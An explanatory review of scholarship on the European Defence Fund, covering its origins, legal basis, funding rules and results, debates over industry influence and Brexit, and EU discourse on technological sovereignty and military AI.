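# Scholarly analysis of the European Defence Fund and the EU's turn to military technology

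## What is the European Defence Fund, and why do scholars see a turn in it?

The European Defence Fund (EDF) is the European Union's programme for joint military research and development. Between 2021 and 2027, it provides about €1 billion a year from the EU budget for companies, research institutes and universities from different member states to work together on new military technology. The projects include interceptors against hypersonic missiles, a patrol corvette, drones, cyber defence and artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs the Fund through its department for defence industry and space. The Fund does not equip armies; member states keep their own armed forces and decide what to buy for them.

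A small group of political scientists has followed the Fund since before it opened. Raluca Csernatoni, of the Brussels think tank Carnegie Europe, works on EU defence policy and emerging technologies. Antonio Calcara studies how governments and arms firms bargain over joint European weapons programmes. They and their colleagues want to know how the EU came to fund military research after keeping it out of its research budget for decades, and whether this changes what kind of organisation the EU is.

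### From civilian research to a defence budget

The EU has funded research through multi-year Framework Programmes since the 1980s. In the latest two, Horizon 2020 (2014–2020) and Horizon Europe (2021–2027), legislators reserved the ordinary grants for research with an exclusive focus on civil applications. That rule governed a project's stated purpose, but it did not exclude arms manufacturers and could not control how anyone later used the results.

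Much of this technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. For example, a sensor that spots small boats for a coastguard will also spot them for a navy. *The EU's Defense Ambitions* (Csernatoni, 2021) describes how dual-use projects became more common within the Framework Programmes, in fields such as border security, maritime surveillance, space and cybersecurity. So civilian and military research already overlapped when the EU began to fund openly military work.

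ENAAT's *What is the European Defence Fund?* (2019), a leaflet by a network of groups that campaign against the arms trade, traces the Fund back to a €1.5 million Pilot Project adopted in October 2014. The Preparatory Action on Defence Research followed, with €90 million for 2017–2019. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) treats this programme as the real beginning, the first attempt to fund defence research directly from EU money and not just through member states' joint initiatives. The European Defence Industrial Development Programme, with €500 million for 2019 and 2020, then took the EU beyond research into the development of military products. The yearly budgets were roughly €30 million for the Preparatory Action, €250 million for the Development Programme and €1 billion for the Fund.

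The legislators could fund defence research without repealing the civilian rule. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695* (2021), which established Horizon Europe, lists defence research as a separate specific programme with its own law. On paper, the Fund is therefore a branch of the EU's research programme, alongside the civilian branch.

### How a project gets its money

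Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), the fund's yearly cycle starts with a work programme, which lists the topics on which the Commission will accept proposals and sometimes sets functional requirements for the equipment. The Commission drafts the programme with a committee of member-state representatives, starting from military priorities that the states have already agreed among themselves. The Commission may not adopt the programme if the committee delivers no opinion, so the governments have a good deal of control at this stage.

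The Commission then publishes calls for proposals. Applicants must normally form a consortium of at least three organisations established in three different member states or associated countries (Norway and, since an amendment of December 2025, Ukraine). One company cannot meet the requirement with three of its own subsidiaries. Feasibility studies are exempt, as are projects on "disruptive" technology, which could radically change how armed forces operate. The average project has 19 participants from eight countries, well above the minimum.

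Independent experts, whose names are not public, help the Commission score the proposals. The criteria include technical excellence, the competitiveness of European industry, new cross-border cooperation and less dependence on suppliers outside the EU. About a third of proposals succeed. The Commission also screens proposals for ethical problems before it signs a grant, and the law bars funding for some autonomous weapons. A call published in one year normally leads to signed grants by the end of the next, and the first EDF projects started only in early 2023.

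How much the EU pays depends on how close the work is to a finished product. Research can receive 100% of its eligible costs, and so can studies and design work on the development side. For a prototype the basic rate drops to 20%. For testing, qualification and certification it is at most 80%. Bonuses come on top:

- 10 percentage points if the project belongs to Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), a framework in which groups of member states commit themselves to joint military projects;
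- 10 points if medium-sized companies receive at least 15% of the costs;
- a variable number of points for work given to small firms, with a double weight for those in countries other than the larger partners' own.

The bonuses together cannot exceed 35 percentage points. For example, a prototype with eligible costs of €100 million receives a basic grant of €20 million. The grant rises by 10 points if the project is part of PESCO and by another 20 if 10% of the work goes to small firms in other countries, for a total of €50 million. National governments or the companies must cover the rest. From the prototype stage onwards, the consortium must also show, with documents from the national authorities, that at least two countries intend to buy the product or use the technology. The EU owns none of the results of a development project, and each government keeps control of its own arms exports.

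### An industrial programme in law

The choice of legal basis affects both the voting rules and the European Parliament's role. According to the preamble of its regulation, the Fund rests on the treaty articles for industrial competitiveness and research. Under those articles, the Parliament legislates together with the Council, where the national governments sit and can decide by majority. Foreign and defence policy mostly requires unanimity and gives the Parliament a much smaller role.

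The Fund also faces a legal obstacle in Article 41(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which bars the EU from charging to its budget any expenditure arising from operations with military or defence implications. Member states have therefore paid for the EU's military missions through separate arrangements since the first one in 2003. The Fund's legality was disputed well before it opened. *Legal Issues Relating to the Establishment of a European Defence Fund* (Fischer-Lescano, 2018) examined the question for the left-wing group in the European Parliament.

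Whether the prohibition covers the Fund depends on what "operations" means. If it means deployments, a grant to design a tank is not an operation and the prohibition does not apply. If the prohibition was meant to keep the common budget out of military affairs generally, calling the grant industrial policy looks like a way around it. EU courts decide such questions by a measure's main aim and content, so the wording of the Fund's objective matters. Its stated aim is a competitive, efficient and innovative defence industry. It mentions strategic autonomy, the EU's stated aim of being able to act in security and defence without depending on others, only as something to which such an industry "contributes". Reading "operations" as deployments fits the words of the treaty better, but it would let the budget pay for nearly everything short of sending troops.

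### How much money, and what has it bought?

Sources give different totals for the Fund, usually €7.3 billion or about €8 billion, and both are right. The Commission had proposed €13 billion. The legislators settled on about €8 billion, the figure that Sebastian Clapp, in *The interim evaluation of the European Defence Fund*, still uses in a briefing for the Parliament. A footnote in the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025) explains the rest. The EU moved roughly €2.2 billion out of the Fund to other purposes, mainly a planned defence industry programme and a satellite network, and put €1.5 billion in under a scheme for strategic technologies. That leaves €7.3 billion. (The amended law has a third figure, €9.453 billion, because it counts the addition but not the withdrawals.)

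Five rounds of calls have now produced results. Daniel Fiott (2026), a defence analyst at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, compiled the totals:

| Call | EU funding | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €1.2 billion | 61 |
| 2022 | €832 million | 41 |
| 2023 | €1.2 billion | 61 |
| 2024 | €910 million | 62 |
| 2025 | €1.07 billion | 57 |
| Total | €5.2 billion | 282 |

The law sets aside a third of the money for research and two thirds for development, with some room to shift between them. Research received 40% in 2024, ten percentage points above the average of the three previous years (Fondation Robert Schuman, 2025).

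The Fund's €1 billion a year is about 11% of all defence research and development spending in the EU, by the European Commission's estimate, so national ministries still spend most of the money. But governments have mostly spent their money at home, and the Fund pays for around half of the defence research that European countries do together. In 15 member states, most of them with small defence industries, the Fund's first round of grants matched or exceeded the national defence research and development budget.

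It is much harder to say what the money has achieved. When the Commission finished its evaluation in June 2025, no EDF project was complete, and there was no baseline because no similar fund had existed before. The evaluators therefore relied on participation figures, results from the two precursor programmes and consultations with some 330 organisations, many of them grant recipients, so their positive findings call for caution. The most concrete examples in the accompanying report, the European Commission's *The European Defence Fund* (2025), are precursor projects: autonomous functions for ground vehicles that clear minefields and evacuate casualties in Ukraine, and surveillance software that Ukrainian forces use. The report's figure for the economic benefit, at most an extra 0.025% of EU GDP in 2030, is a projection from a model.

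The Commission acknowledged that some development projects still lacked complete financing several years after they started, because governments had not agreed on the terms for paying their share. Its internal quality-control board rated the evaluation "positive with reservations" (*Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2025). Even with the 2025 results, the public data do not show how successful any given project has been, as Fiott points out.

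### After 2027

The Fund expires with the EU's current long-term budget at the end of 2027. For 2028–2034 the Commission has proposed €131 billion for defence, security and space together, which Clapp puts at five times the present amount. It wants to put this money in a new European Competitiveness Fund, alongside programmes for civilian technology. Nobody yet knows how much would go to the kind of research and development the EDF supports. In March 2026, with the budget still under negotiation, a Commission official told members of the Parliament that the EDF's logic should continue "with an appropriate budget", according to Agence Europe's *European Defence Fund is a success and should therefore be continued*. In *EDF 2.0*, a European Policy Centre brief from the same month, Paul Taylor worries that the rush to rearm will squeeze out long-term research.

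AGILE, a smaller programme that is already law, offers fast grants to small firms, including those that adapt civilian technology for military use. It is meant to get prototypes to soldiers sooner than the EDF's slow cycle allows. The Parliament approved it by 536 votes to 101 on 6 October 2026 (The Brussels Times, *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield*, 2026), and the governments adopted it six days later (Council of the EU, *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation*, 2026). Its budget of €115 million is about a tenth of what the EDF awards in a year.

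### The claim that opened the debate

In March 2019, when the Fund was still planned at about €13 billion, Csernatoni and Martins (2019) wrote in *The European Defense Fund*, a PRIO brief, that it could "fundamentally challenge the nature" of the EU "as a peace project". They acknowledged the case for the Fund, which was that Europe needed strategic autonomy and its arms industry was falling behind. But they were concerned about the EU's political priorities, who governs defence, and output legitimacy, the acceptance that an institution earns through its results.

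In the European Data Journalism Network's *Is a new EU defence on its way?* (2019), Martins said that public investment in defence research is "not necessarily a bad thing". But for spending on this scale to be acceptable, Martins argued, people should know the rules for choosing projects, and the European and national parliaments should be better informed than they were.

"Peace project" can mean two things here. One is peace among the members. The EU's first ancestor, the European Coal and Steel Community, pooled the industries France and Germany had relied on to fight each other, and a programme that makes French and German arms firms work together arguably continues that idea. The other is the EU's reliance on trade, aid and law instead of force in dealing with the rest of the world. The 2019 claim is much stronger in this second sense, but even here the EU had not relied only on civilian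 means. When Csernatoni later described a move from a "purely civilian international actor" to a potential military power, she passed over nearly two decades of EU military missions.

A good test of a turn is whether the EU's institutions now pursue military strength for its own sake, rather than as a by-product of helping industry. A first payment for military research from the common budget seems too weak a test, because the EU made one years ago, for a pilot project that cost less than a single armoured vehicle. The civilian research programme is one place to look for evidence. The European Commission already uses EDF calls to adapt technology from civilian EU projects for defence, and has found more than 20 Horizon Europe projects with strong links to defence.

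*The governance of the European Defence Fund* (2019), published by the Brussels peace research institute GRIP, found analysts split between those who saw the Fund as a step towards common defence policies and those who saw it mainly as a large subsidy to arms producers. The Commission measures the Fund's success by whether member states buy what it helps to develop. If they mostly don't once the projects end, the second group will have the stronger case, and the turn will have been more in industrial policy than in military power.

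## Why did the EU start paying for military technology?

In the early 2010s, the European Commission turned down a plan from Catherine Ashton, then the EU's foreign policy chief, to spend EU money on defence research. According to Csernatoni, the Commission under José Manuel Barroso saw no chance of a larger budget after the financial crisis and did not want to take the money from civilian research. It also feared that the funds would strengthen the European Defence Agency (EDA), a rival body that answers to national governments. Yet in September 2016 Barroso's successor, Jean-Claude Juncker, announced the European Defence Fund.

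Scholars disagree about what had changed. Some point to the arms companies that advised the Commission, others to a fear, dating back to the 1960s, of falling behind the United States. Still others think that Commission officials had long wanted a role in defence and took the opportunity when Britain voted to leave the EU.

### Arms companies as advisers

Csernatoni gives arms companies a central role in her account. She describes a European defence technological and industrial complex (EDTIC), a network of EU institutions, arms firms, states and expert groups that shapes EU defence research. The phrase adapts "military-industrial complex", the term for close ties among a country's armed forces, arms makers and politicians. She admits to using it "in a polemical manner". The network she describes is looser than a national military-industrial complex. Its members compete as well as cooperate,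 and the companies are also loyal to their home governments.

She reads official documents and traces who sat on the Commission's advisory bodies. Her account starts with security research, meaning technology for borders, policing and counter-terrorism. In 2003 the Commission set up a "Group of Personalities" that included BAE Systems, Diehl, EADS (now Airbus), Finmeccanica (now Leonardo), Indra and Thales. A year later the group called for an EU programme to bridge civilian and defence research, and a security research programme followed in 2007. Burkard Schmitt, who drafted the group's report, later became defence director of ASD, the industry's European lobby association.

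The Commission did the same for defence in March 2015, when Commissioner Elżbieta Bieńkowska convened a second Group of Personalities. Its report, EUISS's *European Defence Research* (2016), lists 16 members:

- seven company executives, from Airbus, BAE Systems, Finmeccanica, Indra, Liebherr-Aerospace, MBDA and Saab;
- the heads of two research organisations, Fraunhofer in Germany and TNO in the Netherlands;
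- five serving or former politicians: Carl Bildt, Michael Gahler, Elisabeth Guigou, Bogdan Klich and Federica Mogherini, who was then the EU's foreign policy chief;
- two policy experts, Teija Tiilikainen of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs and Nick Witney, a former head of the EDA.

None of the members came from a peace or arms-control organisation. Their aides worked out the text with Commission officials and the EU Institute for Security Studies, the EU's foreign policy think tank.

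Csernatoni also worries that parliaments have too little control over all this, partly because they lack technical experts of their own. In the European Parliament, some of the members best placed to scrutinise the Fund had helped to bring it about. The Parliament created the 2014 pilot project while the Commission was still reluctant. Gahler, a German member, led that effort and then sat in the 2015 group. He also became president of the Kangaroo Group, a forum where members meet companies such as Airbus, MBDA and Safran.

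### Does a seat show influence?

Emily O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, came close to answering this question in *Decision in case 811/2017/EA* (2018). ENAAT, a network that opposes the arms trade, had complained that the Commission left the group advising it on defence research off its public register of expert groups. The Commission replied that the group had given only strategic, political advice. O'Reilly disagreed. The group had asked for at least €3.5 billion for defence research in 2021–2027, and the Commission's plan of November 2016 included the same figure. Companies from the group later won grants, including Leonardo, which led Ocean2020, a maritime surveillance project with a budget of about €35 million.

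O'Reilly wrote that it "defies common sense" for the Commission to escape its transparency rules by adding a politician to a group. She did not find maladministration, because the politicians' presence made it hard to call this an expert group, but she asked the Commission to publish the agendas and minutes. The Commission later promised more openness, and the campaigner Laëtitia Sédou hoped this would end the use of such groups to "circumvent" the rules (Statewatch's *EU Commission promises transparency for all groups influencing EU policy*, 2019).

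All this establishes access. To establish influence, one needs a decision that would have gone differently without the companies. The decision to begin is a poor candidate, since the heads of the member states' governments called for a trial programme in December 2013, more than a year before the group existed. (Csernatoni could fairly answer that companies had by then been advising the Commission for ten years.)

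The group may have had more influence on the terms of the funding. It wanted grants to cover all direct costs, and the Fund's research grants now can. The Commission also proposed the €3.5 billion, although the final law gave research only about €2.65 billion. The group considered the EDA the natural body to run EU defence research. The EDA did run the trial programme, but the Commission kept control of the Fund and lets the EDA attend the programme committee only as an observer. BAE Systems had a seat in the group, but this did not protect it after Brexit, because the Fund restricts companies under foreign control. British and American companies fought hard against this rule, according to Taylor.

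Fiott counted how often each organisation took part in EDF-funded projects from 2021 to 2025. The table compares the ten most frequent participants with the members of the 2015 group.

| Organisation | EDF participations | Seat in the 2015 group |
|---|---|---|
| Thales (France) | 105 | No |
| Leonardo (Italy) | 75 | Yes |
| Indra (Spain) | 68 | Yes |
| Fraunhofer (Germany) | 60 | Yes |
| Saab (Sweden) | 53 | Yes |
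| TNO (Netherlands) | 50 | Yes |
| Austrian Institute of Technology | 47 | No |
| Safran (France) | 45 | No |
| Rheinmetall (Germany) | 40 | No |
| CEA, the French atomic energy commission | 32 | No |

Five of the top six had a seat, but they are also some of the largest defence companies and applied research institutes in Europe. The Commission would have wanted them as advisers, and they would have won a lot of grants under almost any rules. Thales came first without a seat in 2015, though it had one in 2003. A fair test would compare organisations of similar size with and without seats, and comparing Thales with Leonardo does not support the idea that seats bring grants. The counts also measure participation, not money, and can make a company that bids through several national subsidiaries look smaller than it is.

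The stronger version of Csernatoni's argument is that companies shaped the agenda by helping to define the problem as a weak arms industry, which meant the solution was bound to involve money for arms companies. This is plausible but harder to test. Her paper deliberately gives less attention to national governments and armed forces, so we cannot tell from it how much of the same agenda they would have pursued anyway.

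### Who takes part, and the case for the Fund

French organisations have led 72 of the 282 projects, ahead of Spain with 48, Greece with 32, Italy with 30 and Germany with 21. The French lead may be growing, as France coordinated 18 of the 57 projects from the 2025 call, compared with about a quarter of those from the four earlier calls.

The money, however, is now spread more widely across countries. Taylor reports that Spain, France and Greece together received 63% of it in the first year and now receive 40%, while the shares of the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia have grown. Fiott finds that Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Estonia, Luxembourg, Poland and Romania have increased their participation every year. Cyprus had 20 organisations in the 2025 projects, only one fewer than Finland. Small and medium-sized firms make up 43% of the Fund's beneficiaries but receive roughly 20% of the money.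 These figures probably reflect the Fund's bonus rules as much as any weakening of the big companies.

Fiott also gives a total of 3,171 "unique entities", but this is the sum of five yearly counts, so an organisation that took part every year is counted five times. The total can therefore make the programme look more open than it is. The real number lies between 692, the highest count for a single year, and 3,171. Taylor's figure of about 700 for the first four years seems too low, because it would mean that almost no new organisations joined after 2021.

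Fiott considers the Fund a success but thinks it is too small. Arms companies, small firms and laboratories from different countries now work together routinely, and Fiott counts the ideas and working methods they develop as results, even when a project produces no weapon. Fiott wants the Fund to have substantially more money and officials to be less afraid of paying for projects that fail.

Taylor compares the Fund with DARPA, the American agency for high-risk military research, where managers can pick ambitious projects and quickly cancel weak ones. The Fund instead spreads small grants widely, which Taylor considers necessary for political support because governments want a return for their own industries. He thinks the Fund's strength "lies in legitimacy and integration". But he accepts part of the critics' case, agreeing that industry already has substantial influence through its home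 governments and the EDA, and that giving companies a direct role in defining the calls could create conflicts of interest.

The supporters point to a real problem. In her foreword to the 2016 report, Bieńkowska noted that member states had cut their spending on defence research and technology by 27.6% between 2006 and 2013. They did less than 10% of this work jointly, although they had agreed on 20%. This is a good reason for some common programme, but it does not explain why the money should come from the EU budget, when governments could have put more into the agency they already controlled.

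### The old fear of a technology gap

In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries of EU Defence*, Martins and Mawdsley (2021) trace the Fund to a belief that took hold in the late 1960s, well before the advisory groups. At that time, the French journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber and others warned that American technology was leaving Europe behind. The belief was that Europe would become dependent on the United States unless it closed the gap, and that military research would help close it because it also produced civilian inventions and economic growth.

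They call this a sociotechnical imaginary, a term from the science-studies scholar Sheila Jasanoff. She defines it as a vision of a desired future that people hold collectively, institutions stabilise and officials perform in public. It draws on shared ideas of how society should work, and its believers expect science and technology both to deliver that future and to gain from it. In *How the Past and the Future shaped the European Defence Fund*, a summary for the blog of the journal JCMS, Mawdsley and Martins apply this concept to EU history. Advocates promoted the vision for decades, the EU institutions stabilised it in the early 2000s, and the Fund gave it material form.

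History supports the claim that the idea is old. In 1976 the Belgian prime minister, Leo Tindemans, proposed a European armaments agency, and that year European governments formed a group to become less dependent on American weapons. The theory also explains why officials found the companies' arguments so reasonable, which the lobbying account leaves open. Companies would not have had to win officials over if the officials already believed that military research made Europe richer and more independent.

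The "imaginary" is partly based on fact. Lappas (2025) notes in *Adapting not emulating* that the United States spends ten times as much as the EU on defence research and development. It also puts about 2.7% of its defence budget into early-stage research and technology, against 1.6% in the EU. The promised civilian benefits are less certain. As early as 1996, the Commission wrote that the relationship between military and civilian technology had changed since the 1960s and that arms makers increasingly relied on civilian technology. Mawdsley and Martins call the old dynamics "in many ways, a story of the past". Yet the belief still helps people argue for defence funding. In December 2025 the EUISS, the institute that had helped to write the 2016 report, presented larger defence budgets as a way to improve Europe's competitiveness as well as its security.

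This belief cannot by itself explain why officials acted in 2016, since they had held it for almost fifty years. Barroso's Commission had the same history behind it and still said no. According to Béraud-Sudreau's *Europe's Other Arms Production Problem* (2024), EU plans for the arms industry go back to the 1990s, but governments and the Commission began to carry them out only in 2016.

### The Commission and the governments

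*Emerging Security Technologies and EU Governance*, edited by Calcara, Csernatoni and Lavallée (2020), examines governance rather than looking for a single cause. Governance here means how officials, companies, experts and states jointly steer a technology when none of them is fully in charge. Calcara's chapter treats the EDA and the Parliament's defence subcommittee as a "discursive coalition", allies who promote defence research with the same arguments. Fiott writes about the Fund and dual-use technologies, and Martins and Neven Ahmad about dual-use technology in the earlier security research programme.

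The editors told the blog Europe of Knowledge, in an interview with the same title as their book, that the shift to military research was "multi-causal". The EDA, the Commission, the Parliament and industry had all pushed for it, "for different reasons". This fits the failure of Ashton's plan, when the Commission and the EDA competed for the same money. But a list of causes is hard to disprove, and it does not show which of them were necessary for the Fund to be created.

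Calcara's work on joint weapons programmes compares France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom to explain why governments join some programmes and stay out of others. In a later article, Calcara and Luis Simón find that governments watch closely how much they gain relative to their partners. In the planned Franco-German fighter programme, for example, the French manufacturer, Dassault, worries about its intellectual property, and France needs an aircraft light enough to take off from a carrier, while Germany has no carriers. An EU grant makes cooperation cheaper, but it cannot settle a dispute like that. Cooperation is probably easier in early research, before anyone has to decide whose factory builds the product.

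Pierre Haroche and Calle Håkansson see the Commission as the main actor. Haroche's account is neofunctionalist: integration in one field creates reasons and opportunities for integration in the next. He argues that the Commission used its existing powers over research and industry to enter defence, where it had none. This explains the Fund's unusual legal basis and why the Commission did not hand the Fund to the EDA, as the 2016 group had wished. Catherine Hoeffler has reported that even the Commission's legal service had doubts about the proposal. But Hoeffler also stresses how firmly governments refuse the Commission any say over military operations, and later work by Hoeffler and colleagues is closer to the view that the EU is an instrument of its member states.

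Bora (2026), in *Isomorphic Spillover and Its Limits*, draws on all of these authors and on 15 interviews with officials, lobbyists and defence experts. Bora argues that the EU came under pressure to imitate states. At first it copied the American model of defence research. Then, in a 2016 speech, Juncker presented defence as proof that the EU could protect its citizens, three months after the British voted to leave and while Eurosceptic parties were growing. Bora also cites Donald Trump's election, but that came two months after Juncker's speech, so it can only have helped the plan along.

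Bora's evidence also shows the limits of the Commission's ambition. Haroche observes that smaller states supported a strong role for the Commission because they wanted to stop France from dominating the Fund. The governments then kept a vote on every yearly programme. The Fund that resulted looks little like DARPA, its American model. The European Parliament estimates that it spends between €40 million and €90 million a year on disruptive technology, so DARPA outspends it by at least 40 to 1. The old vision can explain why people wanted a European DARPA, but the Fund spreads its money so widely because governments bargained over it.

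Brexit and the Commission's use of it seem to be the best-supported explanation for the reversal between the Barroso and Juncker Commissions. The companies' influence is clearer in the funding terms than in the decision to fund military technology.

### What the war in Ukraine changed

The Fund opened in 2021, so Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 cannot explain its creation. After the invasion, scholars also had to explain why the EU moved from paying for research to helping governments buy weapons. The EU agreed €500 million for ammunition production in 2023 and up to €150 billion in loans for arms purchases in 2025. Bora regards this as the first time a direct military threat drove EU policy on the arms industry.

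The Fund's investment stayed steady in most fields after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but underwater warfare and ground combat were exceptions. Fiott finds no underwater warfare projects before the invasion and six after it, while ground combat projects rose from five to 15.

In 2025, Marsh, Martins and Mawdsley described a *European Iron Network* of governments, firms, EU institutions, and sources of finance and innovation. The name recalls the "iron triangle" of legislators, officials and contractors in American politics. Their network resembles Csernatoni's complex but puts more emphasis on investors and on national governments, which she had left in the background. That emphasis seems right now that governments are placing large orders and the EU is lending them the money. By the Commission's estimates, which Bora cites, the share of purchases from outside the EU rose from 60% to 78%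 after the invasion. One would expect governments to buy from European arms companies instead if those companies had captured policy as fully as some critics suggest.

Mawdsley and Martins have also revised their theory. They had described one vision that grew stable over decades, but in *War economy vs European Silicon Valley* (2025) they find two competing visions. Supporters of a war economy want factories that can produce weapons in large numbers, while supporters of a European Silicon Valley look to disruptive and dual-use technology. The two camps disagree about time, financing and "ontology", which roughly means what they take defence to consist of. For example, a shell factory can supply an army at war, but a new kind of sensor may take a decade and a lot of private capital to develop.

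The two visions are compatible in principle, as Mawdsley and Martins point out, but they lead to different policies and compete for the same budgets. The EDF supports both visions. It has put €150 million into a facility that backs private investment funds for defence start-ups, and runs hackathons for new inventors. Its 2026 call includes a main battle tank and a multiple rocket launcher.

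## How do the ideas of technological sovereignty and an AI race shape EU policy?

The aim of technological sovereignty is for Europe to control, or at least be able to choose, the technologies it relies on. The European Commission took up the phrase under Ursula von der Leyen, its president since 2019, and often uses "digital sovereignty" to mean much the same thing. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, said that digital sovereignty rested on computing power, control over data and secure connectivity. But EU institutions have not defined the term clearly or used it consistently, according to *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'*, a comparison of European and American AI policy.

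The vagueness of "technological sovereignty" has practical consequences. If Europe has to control a technology, it needs its own chip factories and data centres, but if it only has to be able to choose, a second reliable supplier may be enough and would be much cheaper.

Csernatoni and Justinas Lingevicius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, study how talk of technological sovereignty and a global AI race affects policy. They think the words officials use help determine what counts as a problem and who should solve it. Calcara pays more attention to who makes the technology and what would lead them to make it for European armed forces.

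### How a vocabulary of states reached the EU

Sovereignty traditionally belongs to states. In *The EU's hegemonic imaginaries*, Csernatoni (2022) asks what happened when the EU, which is not a state, began to claim it.

Csernatoni begins with strategic autonomy. Her earlier article, *The EU's Rise as a Defense Technological Power* (2021), traced this idea to French strategic thinking. From the 1990s it usually meant that the EU should be able to run modest military operations in its own neighbourhood without the United States or NATO. The EU's Global Strategy of June 2016 put the idea on the foreign policy agenda, though officials had long discussed how to preserve a competitive European arms industry.

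The idea of strategic autonomy then spread beyond defence. Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief at the time, called it a "process of political survival" and wanted to extend its logic to other sectors. The Commission began to speak of technological, digital and data sovereignty. In the Commission's 17-page plan of February 2021 for linking the civil, defence and space industries, Csernatoni counted eight uses of "technological sovereignty" and 31 of "synergies".

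Political scientists distinguish "high politics", such as war and the survival of the state, from "low politics", such as research grants and technical standards. Csernatoni argues that the new vocabulary brought the logic of high politics into low politics. For example, officials might once have judged a subsidy for computer chips by its effect on jobs and prices, but they can now defend it as necessary for Europe's independence. She told Belgium's Cyber Security Coalition that the word "sovereignty" is "intrinsically linked to a statecraft political imaginary", and that its use shows how important EU circles consider the subject.

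She calls strategic autonomy and technological sovereignty "floating signifiers", terms without a fixed meaning that different groups try to define. An arms company can take technological sovereignty to mean European weapons, while a privacy campaigner takes it to mean citizens' control over their data, and both can support the same programme. She calls the effect "hegemonic" because one reading, here the security reading, starts to shape how everyone thinks about technology policy. This opens "windows of opportunity" for EU policymakers to act in fields where governments might otherwise have resisted. She does not think the process is complete, since the meaning of the terms is still unsettled.

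The documents show that the vocabulary spread. *Digital sovereignty, geopolitical imaginaries, and the reproduction of European identity*, a study of specific technology projects, offers further evidence. It finds that the projects treat Europe's weak digital industries as a security issue. They also treat China, and to a lesser degree the United States, as threats in matters such as espionage and data protection.

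The language of technological sovereignty and an AI race may not have changed how much governments were willing to spend. They cut the EDF's planned budget while this language was spreading. In 2021, Csernatoni attributed the cut to some states wanting a smaller EU budget overall, or expecting to get less out of the Fund than they put in. The language may have had more effect on which technologies received attention than on the total sum.

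### The language of an AI race

In her conference paper *Artificial (In)Security and the EU*, Csernatoni examines the buzzwords around military AI, including "arms race", "disruptive technologies", "defence sovereignty" and "technological supremacy". She regards these words as "performative", meaning that using them helps bring about what they describe. If officials believe they are in a race, they will count any delay as a loss and may fund projects mainly because a rival has them. The paper's abstract leaves open whether the buzzwords influence the EU's research priorities.

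The race metaphor is hard to avoid, even for its critics. Csernatoni has described the debate on AI as a "failure of imagination" because it keeps returning to old ideas of competition and races. Yet in 2025 she wrote that the global competition for AI supremacy "has never been more intense or geopolitically contested". The two statements are compatible if the competition is real and the metaphor makes it worse, but critics then have to explain how Europe should respond to rivals who believe they are in a race.

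*Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025), a collection of short essays on AI and war, takes up the same theme. It grew out of a May 2024 seminar in The Hague paid for by EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded project. The introduction argues that stories about AI's unstoppable progress make its military use seem inevitable, and so discourage people from asking whether they want it.

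Csernatoni's own essay is about large technology companies. She borrows the idea of "Empire" from the political theorists Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, who used it for a form of power that has no territorial centre and operates across borders. She argues that arms companies historically served as proxies for their states, whereas companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon have influence of their own because they control data, computing power, skilled staff and the infrastructure that governments use. She points to Ukraine, where these companies and the satellite network Starlink have become prominent in the war.

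This extends her earlier account of a European defence complex. If she is right about "AI Empire", some of the companies with the most power over European defence never sat on a Commission advisory group and do not need an EDF grant. However, the essay says little about the EU itself, and it gives examples of the companies' power but no way to measure it.

She also dismisses talk of superintelligence as speculation that serves the industry. This is the weakest part of her essay, because a forecast that serves the industry can still be correct. Her argument about power does not depend on this dismissal, since control over computing power will be even more valuable if AI becomes as capable as the companies predict.

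Two other contributors discuss how these stories affect armed forces. Marijn Hoijtink argues that militaries have adopted Silicon Valley's faith in experiment, which is largely immune to criticism because any failure can count as a lesson for the next attempt. Jon Lindsay thinks AI makes human institutions more important in war, since people still have to supply the data and decide the force's goals. Lindsay's view weakens the idea of a simple race, because an army with better software could still use it badly.

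### Three ways of talking about military AI

In a conference abstract, *In Search for Military AI in the EU's AI Strategic Discourse*, Lingevicius starts from an inconsistency in how EU institutions approach AI. The Commission's main AI documents left defence out, while the European Defence Agency and the EU's defence funding programmes treated AI as a priority. He planned to compare strategic documents from the Commission, the Parliament, the European Council, two EU agencies and the Commission's expert group on AI, along with speeches and interviews.

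Lingevicius's 2024 article in *Critical Military Studies*, which he summarises in *Tracing Military AI in the EU*, identifies three "frames", or ways of presenting military AI.

| Frame | Where the danger lies | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Europe could fall behind powers such as the United States and China | Build military AI |
| Insecurity | Other countries are in an arms race with a technology that is poorly understood | Find a way through the race, which adds to the uncertainty |
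| Uncontrolled automation | Machines, above all autonomous weapons, could act with too little human involvement | Work with other countries to keep a "human in the loop" |

A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) is a recent example of the transformation frame. It describes AI as a possible source of another "revolution in military affairs", following inventions such as the crossbow, gunpowder, tanks and nuclear weapons.

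The frames support different policies. People who fear falling behind will want more military AI, while those who fear uncontrolled machines will want limits on it. Lingevicius does not rank the frames, but finds that they reflect disagreements among the EU institutions. The Parliament has wanted to bring military matters into AI policy more actively, whereas the Commission has kept them out. The Commission's 2020 White Paper explicitly excluded military uses, as did the EU's later AI Act. The Commission's position is the odder one because it also runs the European Defence Fund, which pays for military AI.

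Lingevicius concludes that the EU is "in between" several kinds of power. It wants to set ethical standards, compete in the market and build military capability. Because AI is dual-use, officials can emphasise its civilian uses while military work on it grows in other programmes. He worries that this makes it hard to hold anyone accountable, since the military work is spread across policies for industry, research and the digital economy.

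Two EDF projects that Tech Policy Press describes in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* show how close military and civilian AI are. FaRADAI, an €18 million project that includes the German sensor maker Hensoldt, develops AI for military settings where data are scarce. EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project led by the Spanish company Indra, automates the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. Indra also aims its AI product, IndraMind, at both defence operations and civil infrastructure.

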